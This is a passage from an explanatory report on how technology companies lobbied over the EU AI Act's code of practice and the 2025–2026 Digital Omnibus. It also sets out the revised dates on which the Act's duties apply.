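After the EU adopted the Act, lobbying shifted to the documents that supply its details. One is a voluntary code of practice, which developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they meet their duties. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) recounted in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that four groups chaired by experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities. Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

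Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* made a similar accusation. It also cited an open letter in which civil society groups objected that the third draft made measures against fundamental rights abuses voluntary.

Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and they know which tests are feasible. That is a practical reason to consult them closely, but it doesn't explain why others should get less of a hearing. Meta had this access, yet still complained of "regulatory overreach" and refused to sign the finished code. In the journal article *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Flores Moleón (2026) describes technology platforms as "co-stewards of regulation" and warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

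### The Digital Omnibus and the current timetable

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data protection, cookies, data sharing and AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving for businesses at €5 billion by 2029. That is small compared with an economy of roughly €18 trillion a year, but compliance costs burden small companies most because they can't spread them over millions of customers.

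Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), which compared the proposals with the industry's positions. Seven of the eight changes it traced closely matched the industry's positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), which remarked that the industry seemed to have done the drafting. Companies got proposals they liked, but the match can't show that they caused them, because the Commission had its own reasons for wanting lighter rules and several governments wanted them too. A fuller test would also count the industry requests that the Commission turned down.

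The Business and Human Rights Centre (2026), which asks companies to answer such accusations, invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond, and none of them did. This is not an admission, but it means their side has to be taken from their position papers. Apple, Snap and TikTok rejected the claims in a separate report on a planned consumer law.

The Commission said it was delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards were unfinished, according to EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes*. Companies could reasonably object to duties when nobody had yet explained how to test compliance. But slow work in the standards committees, where many of the experts come from industry, had then helped to postpone the law. This gives Ansari and Marda's complaint more force than it had in 2023.

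EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) concluded more broadly that companies now know they can attack duties they dislike just before those duties apply. Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and other groups asked legislators to reject the text that negotiators had agreed on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June, which Naranjo called worrying in *The AI Omnibus*. The Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry still found the loosening too slow.

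The main dates are now:

- **August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began, on schedule. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring and policing, 16 months later than planned.
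- **August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

The data protection part of the package is not yet law. National governments agreed a position in October 2026 that would make it easier to use personal data for training AI, according to Rudl (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*. A week later Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, accused Germany and Ireland of supporting a Big Tech campaign against data protection. Data protection law currently matters more to job applicants than the AI Act does, because makers of hiring software don't have to meet the Act's duties on bias and human oversight until December 2027. Applicants rejected by the software can already invoke data protection and discrimination law.
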